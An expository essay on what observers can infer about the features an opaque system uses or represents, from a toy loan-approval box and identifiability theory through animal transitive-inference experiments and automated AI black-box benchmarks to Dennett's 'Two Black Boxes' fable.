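# Inferring what an opaque system represents from its inputs and outputs

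## The problem and a worked example

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose internal workings are hidden. The phrase comes from electrical engineering. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) describes an engineer who is given a sealed box with input terminals, where he may apply any voltage he likes, and output terminals, where he may read whatever he can. The engineer must work out what he can about the contents. The problem sometimes arose in practice, as when a secret bomb-sight broke down and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. Ashby thought the problem extended well beyond engineering. His other examples include a clinician questioning a patient with brain damage and a psychologist watching a rat in a maze. Software that scores loan applicants is also a black box, at least to an outsider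 who can only submit applications and read the decisions.

An observer of an opaque system may want to predict what it will do next, or to know which properties of the input affect its output and whether anything inside the system represents them. Several answers to the second question can fit everything the observer has seen, as a very small example shows.

### A box that grants loans

Suppose a box approves or refuses loans based on three yes/no facts about each applicant: whether they have a steady income (A), own a home (B) and live in a certain district (C). Each input is written as three digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so 110 is someone with a steady income and a home who lives outside the district. In the past records, every home-owner lived in the district and nobody else did, so B and C always match, and only four of the eight possible inputs appear: 000, 011, 100 and 111. The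 box approved 111 and refused the other three.

A feature is a property of the input, given directly or computed from it, on which a decision may depend. A, B and C are features that the application form gives directly. "Has exactly one of income and home" is a feature as well, although nobody enters it on the form. (Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use the word differently. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, they may mean a single neuron, a direction in the space of a network's activity, or a node in a circuit, which is a part of the network that they propose as the mechanism of some behaviour. Here a feature always belongs to the input.)

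A content hypothesis is a claim about which features a particular system uses or represents. The table shows the outputs that four such hypotheses predict for the loan box, with 1 meaning approval.

| Input (A, B, C) | Past decision | A and B | A and C | A and B and C | A and (B or C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
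| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four rules match every past decision, but so do twelve others. A complete rule must assign an output to each of the eight inputs. The records fix four of those outputs and leave two choices for each of the other four, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit. The four in the table refuse everyone without a steady income, while each of the other twelve approves at least one kind of applicant without one. One of the twelve approves people who live in the district and have both income and home, or neither. That would be a strange lending policy, but the records don't rule it out.

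We can still tell from the records that income matters under all sixteen functions, because inputs 011 and 111 differ only in A, and the box refused 011 and approved 111. Inputs 100 and 111 differ only in B and C and also got different decisions, so at least one of those two features matters, but we can't tell which. One of the sixteen functions ignores home ownership ("A and C"), one ignores the district ("A and B"), and the other fourteen depend on all three features.

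A feature matters, or is relevant, if changing it alone changes the output on at least one input. The definition says "at least one" because a relevant feature may make no difference on some inputs. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) gives the example of a classifier that answers positively only for people who are both old and on a high income. For a young person on a low income, changing either age or income alone leaves the answer the same, but it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier ignores both. The same applies to loan applicant 000 if the rule is "A and B".

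### Observational equivalence and identifiability

Statisticians and economists met this difficulty early because they often study mechanisms whose results are all they can see. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) stated the problem in general form in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*. In their terms, a structure is a full specification of the hidden variables and of their relation to the observed ones, and a model is the set of structures that the investigator admits. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same probability distribution of observed variables. A characteristic of a structure is identifiable if it has the same value in every observationally equivalent structure in the model.

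For a black box, hypotheses are observationally equivalent over a stated set of inputs if they predict the same output for every input in the set. A property is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, the available observations are consistent with only one value for it. The four loan hypotheses are equivalent over the four past inputs but not over all eight, because "A and B" and "A and C" predict different outputs for 110. Such an input is called a separating input for the two hypotheses.

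A part can be identifiable even when the whole is not. In the loan box, the past records show that income matters but do not determine the complete rule. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the dictionary article *identification*, give the example of a normally distributed quantity whose mean is the difference of two numbers, μ₁ − μ₂. Infinitely many pairs have the same difference, so observations reveal the difference but not the two numbers, unless the investigator adds an assumption such as μ₂ = 3μ₁.

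Their treatment of regression is even closer to the case of B and C. Suppose the box computed a score, aA + bB + cC, and the observer could read it. If B equals C in every record, the score is the same as aA + (b + c)B. The records then determine the sum b + c but neither weight separately, so a box that puts all of that weight on home ownership gives the same scores as one that puts it all on the district.

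Koopmans and Reiersol treat exact knowledge of the distribution of the observed variables as the limit of what statistical inference can reach. In this example, a million more applicants with B equal to C would not rule out any of the sixteen functions. Assumptions can rule some out. If an observer knows that the box does not use the district, only "A and B" remains. If the observer knows only that the box depends on just two of the three features, two functions remain. Koopmans and Reiersol argued that assumptions should rest on prior knowledge of the phenomenon and possibly on simplicity, but never on the researcher's wish that some characteristic be identifiable.

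### Using a feature and representing it

The hypotheses so far concern which features the system uses, meaning which features its output depends on. To represent a feature, a system must have an internal state that stands for it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) starts from roughly this notion of representation and distinguishes four things that people in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy tend to confuse. A state may carry information about something in the world. That information may be useful for the system's goals. It may be in a format that other parts of the system could read. And the system may actually use it, meaning that the state has later effects in the system or its behavior. For example, a rat in a maze might have brain states that carry detailed information about the texture of the walls. That information is useless for finding the food, but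 would become useful if the rat looked for a place to climb out.

The loan box can have idle states of this sort. It might compute "A and B" and also copy C into a memory cell that no other part of the box reads. The cell would then carry readable information about the district, but the decisions would not depend on it. Whether the box represents C, which it does not use, depends on how much one requires of a representation. No test of the decisions could reveal that the cell exists.

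Researchers who study neural networks often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's internal activity. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, since a network can contain leftovers from earlier processing that its later computation never uses. Some philosophers require more before they call something a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria from Harding (2023): a pattern of activity bears information about a property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. The paper accepts conditions similar to the first two but rejects the third.

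### Three sources of ambiguity

The simplest reason several hypotheses remain is that some inputs are untested. Nobody has submitted 101 or 110 to the loan box. Submitting both would distinguish all four hypotheses in the table, and submitting 001 and 010 as well would reduce the sixteen functions to one. An observer who controls the inputs can remove this kind of ambiguity by testing the remaining inputs, at least when there are few possible inputs.

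A different ambiguity remains even after the observer has tried all eight inputs. Suppose the decisions match "A and B" throughout. An engineer could build such a box with a single component that switches on when A and B are both on. Another engineer could build it to compute "(A or B) and not (exactly one of A, B)". For an applicant with an income and no home, "A or B" and "exactly one" are both on, so this second box refuses. For an applicant with both, "A or B" is on and "exactly one" is off, so it approves. For an applicant with neither, "A or B" is off, so it refuses. The two boxes agree on every possible applicant, but only the second contains a state that is on for people with exactly one of income and home. A hypothesis about use is true of both boxes or neither, because both depend on the same inputs in the same way, but a hypothesis about internal representation can be true of only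 one.

Ashby made the point with nearly the same function. He asked for an electrical network that conducts when, and only when, two relays both carry current. Two contacts in series will do this, and so will an indefinitely large number of more roundabout networks, a result he credits to Claude Shannon. To show that the point applies beyond switches, Ashby compared a heavy wheel, driven through a spring and slowed by liquid, with an electrical circuit whose components are adjusted to match. If the middle of each machine were covered, even infinitely many tests would not distinguish them. He concluded that everything an observer can learn about a box from its inputs and outputs comes from rearranging the record of them.

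In newer work on neural networks, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*) counted the distinct formulas that compute "exactly one of two inputs is on" from "and", "or" and "not" with at most three levels of nesting, and found 56. In networks whose internal quantities vary smoothly, the alternatives can form a continuous range. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies networks that only multiply their input x by one table of weights, W₁, and the result by another, W₂, so the output is W₂W₁x. Transforming the intermediate result by any invertible matrix M and undoing the transformation in the next step gives (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x, which is the same output. The internal representation can therefore drift continuously while the behaviour stays fixed.

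The last source of ambiguity is in the descriptions themselves. Two features are co-extensive if they are present in exactly the same cases. B and C are co-extensive in the loan records only because of who happened to apply, and one applicant with a home outside the district would change that. Other pairs coincide in every possible case. Suppose the law makes every home-owner, and nobody else, liable for a property tax. Then the wire inside the box that carries B is on for all owners and for everyone who owes the tax, and no applicant under that law could be one without the other. Someone who has tried all eight inputs and has the full wiring diagram can still ask whether the wire stands for ownership or for tax liability, and that question may not have an answer.

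A region of the frog's midbrain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog to snap at prey. In a pond, small dark moving things are mostly food. Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether the region's activity represents "frog food" or "small moving object". As Baker and colleagues note, establishing that the region causes the snapping has not settled the question.

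### Content hypotheses and theories of content

The frog debate continues partly because the parties disagree about theories of content as well as about frogs. A theory of content is a general philosophical account of what makes an internal state, in any system, represent one thing rather than another. A content hypothesis is a claim about one particular system, such as that this box uses A and B, or that this wire stands for home ownership. People who agree on every fact about a system's behaviour and wiring can still hold different content hypotheses about it because they hold different theories of content.

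The unread memory cell represents the district under a theory that requires only information, but represents nothing under one that requires actual use. The purely informational theory also has trouble distinguishing contents. If a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, then in a population where B and C always vary together, a wire that carries B represents both home ownership and the district. Baker and colleagues describe a parallel in the visual cortex, where a cell that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one would simultaneously represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture. They regard conclusions about content as theory-laden even for researchers who can intervene on the states, because such conclusions rest on assumptions about the system's goals and how its parts contribute to them.

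Views differ on how much behaviour can show about what a system represents. One view holds that an observer who can choose the inputs can determine which features the system uses by designing the right tests. Another holds that once a hypothesis predicts the system's behaviour, there is nothing more to find out about what it represents. A third holds that there is a further fact about what the system represents, which behaviour alone cannot show.

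## The view that well-chosen inputs reveal the features used

The loan box's past records cannot show whether it uses home ownership or the district. But someone who can submit applications can invent one from a homeowner outside the district and see whether the box approves it.

The experimenter's view is that well-chosen inputs can, in general, reveal which features a system uses, because anyone who can set the input can change a feature and see whether the output depends on it. The view covers only the features used, not the system's internal wiring or internal states that don't affect the output.

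### What a test can refute and what it can support

Suppose an observer thinks the box follows the rule "A and B" and submits 110, an applicant with an income and a home outside the district. The hypothesis alone does not entail an approval. The observer must also assume that the form reached the box as written, that the lender has not changed the rule since the records began, and that nothing else affects the decision, such as the time of day or the previous application. Philosophers of science call these auxiliary assumptions. The hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions together entail an approval, so a refusal shows that at least one of them is false, but logic alone does not determine which. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in physics in 1906, and it applies equally to black boxes.

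The observer can often test the auxiliary assumptions separately. They can resubmit 111, which the box approved in the past. If the box now refuses it, the lender has probably changed the rule, in which case the refusal of 110 is no evidence against "A and B" as an account of the old rule. They can also submit 110 several times, at different hours. Each check relies on different assumptions, so after a few of them it becomes hard to blame the refusal on a typing mistake.

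An output that matches a hypothesis supports it only against rivals that predicted something else. Now suppose the box approves 110. This counts against "A and C" and "A and B and C", which predicted a refusal, but it doesn't distinguish between "A and B" and "A and (B or C)", which both predicted approval.

By Bayes' rule, the new odds between two hypotheses are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the output's probabilities under each. If clerical errors reverse one decision in twenty, an approval of 110 has a probability of 0.95 under "A and B" and 0.05 under "A and C", so the odds of "A and B" against "A and C" rise nineteenfold. The probability is also 0.95 under "A and (B or C)", so the odds between that hypothesis and "A and B" do not change. A second approval of 110 would multiply the odds against "A and C" by nineteen again, for a combined factor of 361, provided the errors are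 independent. If the same clerk misreads the same field every time, the repetition adds almost no evidence.

The decisions on applicants 110 and 101 distinguish all four hypotheses because each hypothesis predicts a different pair: approval then refusal for "A and B", refusal then approval for "A and C", two refusals for "A and B and C", and two approvals for "A and (B or C)". One query would not be enough, since a yes/no answer can only split the hypotheses into two groups.

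If the box answers the two queries by approving 110 and refusing 101, four of the sixteen functions that fit the past records remain. These are "A and B" itself and three that also approve some applicants without an income. Ruling out those three takes either two more queries or the assumption that this lender never lends to people without an income. With many more features, the number of queries needed also becomes a problem.

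### Changing one feature and holding the rest fixed

Applicants 111 and 101 differ only in home ownership. Comparing the box's decisions on them is an intervention, because the experimenter sets one feature and leaves the others as they were. Datta and colleagues turned this idea into Quantitative Input Influence, a method for auditing decision software.

Their example is a moving company that uses software to help with hiring. The software receives each applicant's gender and weight-lifting ability, among other things. The two are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions, so an analyst cannot tell from the decisions alone which one the software uses. This matters legally because an employer may be able to defend a test of lifting ability as a business necessity. The analyst finds that the software approves 20% of the women. The analyst then replaces the gender entry on every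 woman's form with a random value, and the number of approvals does not change. Doing the same with weight-lifting ability raises women's hiring by 20%. The analyst concludes that lifting ability influences women's chances more than gender does.

The general definition has three ingredients. Let X be an applicant drawn from the population. Let Q be the quantity of interest, for instance the share of women whom the software approves. Finally, let X₋ᵢUᵢ be the same applicant with input i replaced by a value drawn at random from the population, independently of the applicant's other inputs. The influence of input i is

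ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ).

Drawing each new lifting score independently from the whole population breaks the correlation between sex and lifting score, so a woman on the altered forms is no more likely than a man to have a low score.

The loan box shows how much depends on the choice of Q. Suppose the four kinds of past applicant are equally common, and the auditor redraws B or C at random, with a 50% chance of getting 1. The table shows the results under each rule.

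| Rule in the box | Decisions that change when the auditor redraws B | Decisions that change when the auditor redraws C | Change in the approval rate after redrawing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A and B and C | 1/8 | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| A and (B or C) | 1/8 | 1/8 | +1/8 |

In the past records, B and C are equally correlated with approval, whichever rule is in the box. After the intervention, the results fully distinguish the first two rules. But an auditor who looked only at the approval rate would miss the influence of B under "A and B", because the number of applicants who lose a loan when they lose a home equals the number who gain a loan when they gain a home. Counting changed decisions detects that influence but doesn't distinguish the last two rules, which the approval rate does. An auditor who kept the individual answers, rather than a summary,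 could distinguish all four rules.

Datta and colleagues also tried the method on real data. They trained four kinds of classifier to predict income from US census records and arrests from a survey of young people, each with and without gender as an input. For logistic regression, the correlation between gender and predicted income was 0.218 with gender as an input and 0.215 without it. For another classifier, on the arrest data, the correlation rose from 0.247 to 0.260 when they removed gender. The measured influence of gender was 0.036 and 0.149 for the two classifiers that received it, and zero for the two that did not. The correlation remains because other inputs carry information about gender, which is a separate problem in real decisions.

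Changing one input at a time can also miss effects that inputs have only in combination. For more than half of 19,537 people in the census data, no single input had any influence on their outcome. Datta and colleagues therefore also redraw several inputs together and split the joint effect among them using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. It averages what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could join the set. For loan applicant 000 under the rule "A and B", this gives A and B half the credit each and C none.

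A feature that the system computes is harder to intervene on. Nobody can change "exactly one of income and home" while holding both income and home ownership fixed. The experimenter has to look instead for a separating input, one for which a rule with that feature and a rule without it give different answers.

### Transitive inference in animals

Experimenters cannot list every rule an animal might use, as they can for the loan box, so psychologists have used logic to construct the test. They teach the animal some relations, work out what follows from them, and see whether the animal behaves as if it had worked that out too. The best-known case is transitive inference, the step from "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" to "A is taller than C".

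The task was first used with children, and Piaget thought that those under about seven could not make the inference. According to the review *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, Bryant and Trabasso suspected in 1971 that the children were just forgetting the premises. They also saw that a child could solve the three-item problem without using B, because A is always the tall one and C never is. So they trained children thoroughly on four pairs of rods, AB, BC, CD and DE, and then asked about B and D, each of which had been the taller in one pair and the shorter in another. Children under seven succeeded. A few years later, researchers adapted the procedure for monkeys and found that the monkeys did about as well as humans, according to *Individual differences could explain the failure in transitive inference formation in pigeons*.

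In the animal version, the items are arbitrary pictures or smells. The animal gets food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. Choosing A is always rewarded, choosing E never is, and B and D are each rewarded in one of their two pairs. The animal is then shown B and D together for the first time. If it has only memorised four separate pairs, it has no basis for choosing. If it goes by how often each item has been rewarded, and B and D have been rewarded equally often, it should be indifferent. If it has arranged the items in the order A, B, C, D, E, it should choose B. The new pair therefore seemed to separate the ordering explanation cleanly from the other two, and many species chose B. Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025), in *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*, list fish, pigeons, crows, jays, rats, monkeys and chimpanzees.

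The weak point is the auxiliary assumption that choosing B and choosing D have earned food equally often. The experimenter decides which choices earn food but does not control which choices the animal makes. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* explains how a difference can arise. An animal soon learns that choosing A always earns food, so it rarely chooses B over A by mistake. C is a less reliable guide to food, so the animal more often mistakenly chooses D over C.

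Suppose an animal sees each pair 100 times and chooses correctly 90 times in each of the two end pairs and 70 times in each of the two middle ones. It has chosen B 80 times and received food on 70 of them, or 87.5%. It has chosen D 120 times and received food on 90, or 75%. An animal that knows nothing about order will choose B over D if it prefers the item rewarded at the higher rate, but D if it prefers the item with more total rewards. So we can't predict the animal's choice from the claim that it "relies on reward history" without specifying how it learns from that history.

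The training sequence can have a similar effect. *Associative models fail to characterize transitive inference performance in rhesus monkeys* (Lazareva, Gazes and colleagues, 2020) explains that experimenters often teach the pairs one after another, starting with A and B. According to reward-based models, this gives the items values that happen to follow the order of the list, with A highest and E lowest.

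Giurfa and colleagues removed the problem by harnessing 211 honey bees in small tubes and presenting five odours with sugar water on a fixed schedule, so that a bee's responses had no effect on what it received. They gave the sugar before the odour that was meant to go unrewarded, which teaches a bee not to expect sugar after that odour. Each bee had 48 trials, and different groups learned the pairs in different orders. In the final test, bees in every group extended their tongues to B and D about equally often. Their responses followed the reward strength of each odour, with extra weight on the most recent experience. The test presented the odours one at a time, so it compared response rates rather than choices between two odours. The result is also weak evidence about other species, since wasps that could move freely in an earlier experiment did prefer B.

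Other experimenters deliberately made the reward history favour the wrong item. An animal given many extra trials of D against E is rewarded more often for choosing D, so if it goes by reward it should come to prefer D to B. Lazareva and colleagues report that after such training some pigeons switched to D while others kept choosing B, so the birds do not all seem to solve the task in the same way. Jensen, Alkan, Muñoz and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, gave monkeys and people extra trials on the last pair of a seven-item list, F and G, and found no later bias towards F in either species.

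Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019), in *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, put reward in conflict with order. Four male rhesus macaques learned lists of seven photographs, A to G, on a touchscreen. The earlier picture in a pair was always correct, but the reward for a correct choice rose from one drop of water for A to six for F. During training, only neighbouring pairs appeared, so E earned five drops with F and none with D, while F earned six with G and none with E. If a monkey chose each picture equally often in both its pairs, E averaged 2.5 drops and F averaged 3, yet E was the correct choice between them. The same conflict arose in four of the six training pairs. In a comparison condition, the rewards decreased from A to F, so reward and order agreed.

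Jensen and colleagues ran the same task on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each option brings. Under the reversed rewards, no setting of the algorithm exceeded 60% correct, even after almost 2,000 trials with all 21 pairs. The monkeys did well above chance, though not as well as when reward and order agreed, and they were more accurate on pairs further apart in the list. A learner that tracks only average reward could not have produced the monkeys' results.

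The evidence for inference about new pairs is weaker. The first time they saw pairs such as B and D, the monkeys under reversed rewards performed close to chance, although each estimate came from only six such trials per animal. The researchers also fitted learning curves, which suggested above-chance accuracy when projected back to the start of testing. They concede that a monkey might have learned ad hoc rules, such as choosing large rewards in some cases and small ones in others, but they think this unlikely because all four animals behaved so similarly.

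Lazareva and colleagues fitted two reward-based models to the sequence of training trials that each of twelve rhesus monkeys had experienced, then used the models to predict performance on new pairs. The better model predicted below-chance performance on every new pair that left out the end items, but the monkeys performed well above chance on those pairs. The model also failed when monkeys learned two seven-item lists and then a single pair joining the end of one to the start of the other. It correctly predicted the monkeys' choices between lists but not their choices within the second list.

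This does not quite refute reward-based explanations in general, because each model combines the idea that animals go by reward with a learning rule and a rule for turning values into choices, and a defender can replace either rule. Lazareva and colleagues anticipated this and argued that a different choice rule could easily fix a model that predicted the right pattern too weakly, but that their model predicted the wrong pattern.

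### How little it takes to learn an order

A learner may not need anything like reasoning to infer the order. In *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) showed that a broad range of simple learning models pass the test after training only on neighbouring pairs. In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) restate and extend this result.

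In the simplest case the model represents the two items of a pair separately and adds up their contributions. Its output for items j and k is then

f(j, k) = rⱼ − rₖ,

where r is a number that the model has learned for each item, and a positive output means that j wins. Training asks for an output of 1 on each neighbouring pair. For five items this requires r_A − r_B = 1, r_B − r_C = 1 and so on. The smallest set of numbers that does it is 2, 1, 0, −1, −2. The model has never seen B with D, but its output for them is 1 − (−1) = 2, so it picks B. For A and E the output is 4. If random noise disturbs the outputs, the model will make fewer mistakes on pairs that lie further apart, as monkeys do.

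At the other extreme, a model could treat every pair as a unit and store the answers in a lookup table. It would learn the training pairs perfectly but would not favor either B or D. Lippl and colleagues describe this range with a single number, the conjunctivity factor α, which is 0 for separate items and 1 for the pure lookup table. In Cheng and Lippl's analysis, every model of this type with α below 1 orders the standard list correctly. Choosing B over D therefore rules out a lookup table, but it does not show how the learner combines the items.

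Cheng and Lippl found a test whose result does depend on α. They train a model on a list in which A beats B, B beats C, and so on down to G, except that E also beats C. C, D and E now form a loop, like rock, paper and scissors, which no set of ranks can represent. A purely additive model gives these three items equal ranks and gets the loop wrong. A model with α between 0 and 1 can memorise the loop, but doing so distorts the ranks on either side, pushing the earlier items down and the later ones up. If α is large enough, or training limits the size of the model's weights strongly enough, the model predicts that F beats B.

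They then fine-tuned four small language models on made-up rankings, such as which of two sports teams would win. The models handled ordinary lists well. When the list contained an exception, they still got most new pairs right on one side of the loop, but comparisons across the loop were erratic, and some models got them systematically wrong, as the theory predicts. Kay and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, trained neural networks that had to hold the first item in memory until the second arrived. The networks reached different solutions, which predicted different behaviour, and people's behaviour on the same task did not match one of the more intuitive solutions.

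According to both the reward account and the order account, the system assigns each item one number and picks the item with the higher number. The number represents average reward in the first account and list position in the second. Reversing the rewards is a good test because the two accounts then predict different choices.

### Making models disagree

Psychologists took decades to devise the better tests of transitive inference. When the rival hypotheses are computer programs, another program can search for inputs on which their outputs differ. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) did this in *Controversial stimuli* for neural networks that recognise images, treating each network as a hypothesis about how people recognise them.

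They start from the premise that ordinary pictures hardly distinguish good networks from each other, because good networks mostly give the right answer. They imagine a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. On ordinary photographs, this network might agree with people more often than one that relied on the animal's appearance.

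A controversial stimulus is an image that two networks classify confidently and differently. To make one, the researchers choose two networks, say A and B, and two digits, say 7 and 3. They start with random noise and score the image x by

min { p_A(7|x), 1 − p_A(3|x), p_B(3|x), 1 − p_B(7|x) },

where p_A(7|x) is the probability that network A gives to a 7 being in the image. The score is the smallest of the four terms, so it is high only if A sees a 7 and no 3 while B sees a 3 and no 7. A program then repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whichever direction raises the score. The researchers accepted images that reached at least 0.75. When people look at such an image, they cannot agree with both networks, so their answer has to count against at least one.

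The first experiment used 720 controversial images, 20 for each pair of nine networks that read handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in these images and in 100 ordinary ones. Most of the networks were discriminative, which means they had learned only to map images to labels. The controversial images for pairs of discriminative networks usually looked like meaningless noise to people, which counted against both networks. The network that best predicted the human ratings was generative. It had learned what images of each digit look like, and it classified a new image by estimating how probable that image would be for each digit.

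A second experiment used small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, seven networks and sixty people. The network that best predicted people's ratings was a hybrid that had learned both to label images and to judge how probable they were. In both experiments, however, every network predicted a person's ratings less well than the average ratings of other people did, so none fully captured how people see. The rankings were different on the ordinary images alone, where the discriminative digit networks predicted people's ratings better than the generative one did, and a discriminative network came first for the photographs.

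The comparison can only find the best of the candidates. If every network relied on the same feature that people ignore, that feature would go undetected because the search depends on disagreement between the networks.

### Automated experimenters

Golan and colleagues had their hypotheses ready before the search began. Other researchers have tried to automate the whole cycle, including thinking up hypotheses. *FIND* (2023), an early test of this, consists of more than 2,000 functions whose rules its designers knew. One returns the capital of any country except those in South America, for which it returns "undefined". An automated agent could query a function as a black box and then had to describe what it did. The choice of queries matters because an agent that tried only France, Japan and Kenya would give a confident description that missed the South American exception.

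Later tests used harder black boxes. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) tested language models on 96 of them in six families, including hidden Boolean circuits, encryption rules and game opponents with a fixed strategy. Agents that study the insides of neural networks follow a similar cycle. The one in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and proposes the next experiments, repeating this until it settles on an answer.

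*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test of black-box experiments. It gave AI agents 18 digital circuits, including processors, an image decoder and a cipher, which ranged from about 3,700 to about 648,000 basic components. An agent could send any signals to a circuit's input pins and read the output pins, as with Ashby's sealed box, and had six hours to submit a replacement. Hidden tests then compared the replacement with the original on every clock tick. In one setting, the agent knew little more than the number and width of the pins. In the other, it also received a description of the circuit's purpose and each pin's role.

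Unlike the loan box, these boxes have memory, so a separating input may have to be a whole sequence. Gou and colleagues give the example of a rebuilt image decoder that works perfectly on an uninterrupted stream but fails when the receiving device pauses or a reset arrives halfway through. An agent will discover the mistake only if it thinks to pause the receiver.

Six AI systems made 648 attempts, and 15.7% of attempts passed every hidden test both with and without descriptions. Descriptions did raise the average functional score, which gives credit for partial success, from 28.3% to 31.8%. The benchmark also combines function and efficiency into one score, on which the original circuit gets 1. Averaged over the 18 circuits without descriptions, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored about 0.47, Kimi K3.1 Pro about 0.12, and the other three systems 0.03 or less. So the best agents can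 work out some large and unfamiliar circuits from inputs and outputs alone, but most attempts still contain errors.

A replacement that passes every test could still differ from its original on an untested sequence, because Gou and colleagues did not prove that any replacement matches its original on every possible sequence. Passing also does not mean that an agent has recovered the original design. Of the 102 replacements that passed every test, 11 beat the original on a combined measure of power, delay and area, so their internal designs must be different.

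## The view that content is whatever best predicts behaviour

According to the predictive view, which philosophers usually call interpretationism or interpretivism, to attribute content to a system is to describe it in a way that predicts what it will do. If two descriptions predict equally well, no further fact makes one right and the other wrong. Two circuits with quite different wiring can give the same output for every sequence of inputs, and on this view the difference in wiring does not in itself affect what they represent. Other philosophers think it can.

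Defenders of the view have mostly applied it to beliefs and desires. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) summarise it roughly like this: a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. If a woman takes an umbrella to work, we can predict a good deal by supposing that she wants to stay dry and expects rain. We have to attribute the desire and the belief together, since the same act would fit someone who wants shade and expects sunshine. The account doesn't require any particular kind of state inside her head.

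The philosopher Daniel Dennett, the view's best-known defender, distinguished three ways of predicting a system, which he called stances. Someone who wants to know a chess computer's next move could trace the currents in its chips (the physical stance) or work through its program (the design stance). They could also assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and look for the best move (the intentional stance). Most chess players could use only the intentional stance.

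### Dennett's two black boxes

Dennett (1992) argued for the intentional stance with a fable, *Two Black Boxes*. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*. A long copper wire connects it to box B, which has a red, a green and an amber light. Whenever scientists press *a*, the red light flashes, and whenever they press *b*, the green one does. They find no exception in a few billion trials, and the amber light never seems to flash. Cutting the wire stops the effect, so they expect to find a simple signal in it, such as a low voltage for *a* and a high one for *b*.

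Each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits down the wire. The scientists open box B and find an ordinary computer with a huge program and database. They can follow any string through it, step by step, until a light comes on. If they resend a string that produced red, it produces red again. Some property must distinguish the red strings from the green ones, but they can't find it.

Next they alter the strings. Changing even one bit almost always turns on the amber light, and nearly all random strings give amber too. Changing one feature while holding the rest fixed works well on the loan box, but here it shows only that almost every bit matters. They can't try every input, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. The scientists then open box A and find another ordinary computer, which reads a fast clock before composing each string and so practically never repeats itself. They still can't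 tell what colour a new string will produce without working through what box B would do with it.

Finally Al and Bo, the programmers who built the boxes, explain how they work. Each had spent years filling a database with true statements about the world, from baseball statistics to the histories of nations, and had added an inference engine, a program that derives further statements from the stored ones. When someone presses button a, box A picks a statement that its database contains or implies, translates it into English and sends it in ASCII, a standard code that represents letters as bits. When someone presses button b, it sends a statement that its database contradicts. Box B translates the English into its internal language and checks it against its own database, then flashes red for true and green for false. It flashes amber for anything that is not a well-formed English sentence,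 which includes nearly every random or altered string.

After this explanation, anyone can write a red string. "Whales don't fly" will do, and "New York is the capital of Spain" gives green. The hypothesis also supplies test cases that neither programmer stored. Probably nobody typed in that three times four is two less than two times seven, but an inference engine with some arithmetic can derive it, since both come to 12. An observer can keep combining statements that produce red and predict red for whatever follows from them, much as psychologists train an animal on neighbouring pairs and then present a new one. (A machine with enough stored answers could pass such tests without inferring anything, which is the basis of a well-known objection to judging content by behaviour.)

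The scientists were wrong to think that a given string always produces the same colour. A sentence stating that box B has received that same sentence fewer than 101 times produces red the first hundred times and green after that. The scientists had almost no chance of finding this exception by altering bits at random.

Dennett accepts that all the bit strings that turn on the red light share some formal property, however complicated, because box B is only a computer manipulating bits. But he thinks nobody could state that property compactly or use it to compose new examples, whereas the description in terms of truth and belief allows both. He adds that it would make no important difference if Bo had been hiding in the box and working the lights by hand. Bo's brain is also a physical mechanism, so it must have some formal description that nobody could use.

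### Truth and what box B "believes"

Some philosophers in the fable object that a red string is not quite the same as a true sentence of English. The wire carries 10,000 bits at a time, or about 1,250 characters, and some truths take far longer to state. Al and Bo also stored a few supposed facts that researchers have since disproved. So the philosophers propose instead that a red string is a fairly short English sentence that box B "believes". Others find faults in that description too, and Al and Bo reply that nobody has a better one.

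"True in English" and "believed true by box B" agree on almost every string anyone is likely to send, but any error in the database gives an input that distinguishes them. A disproved "fact" should give green under the first description and red under the second. An outsider may take a long time to find such an input, since the two databases contain much the same statements as ordinary reference books.

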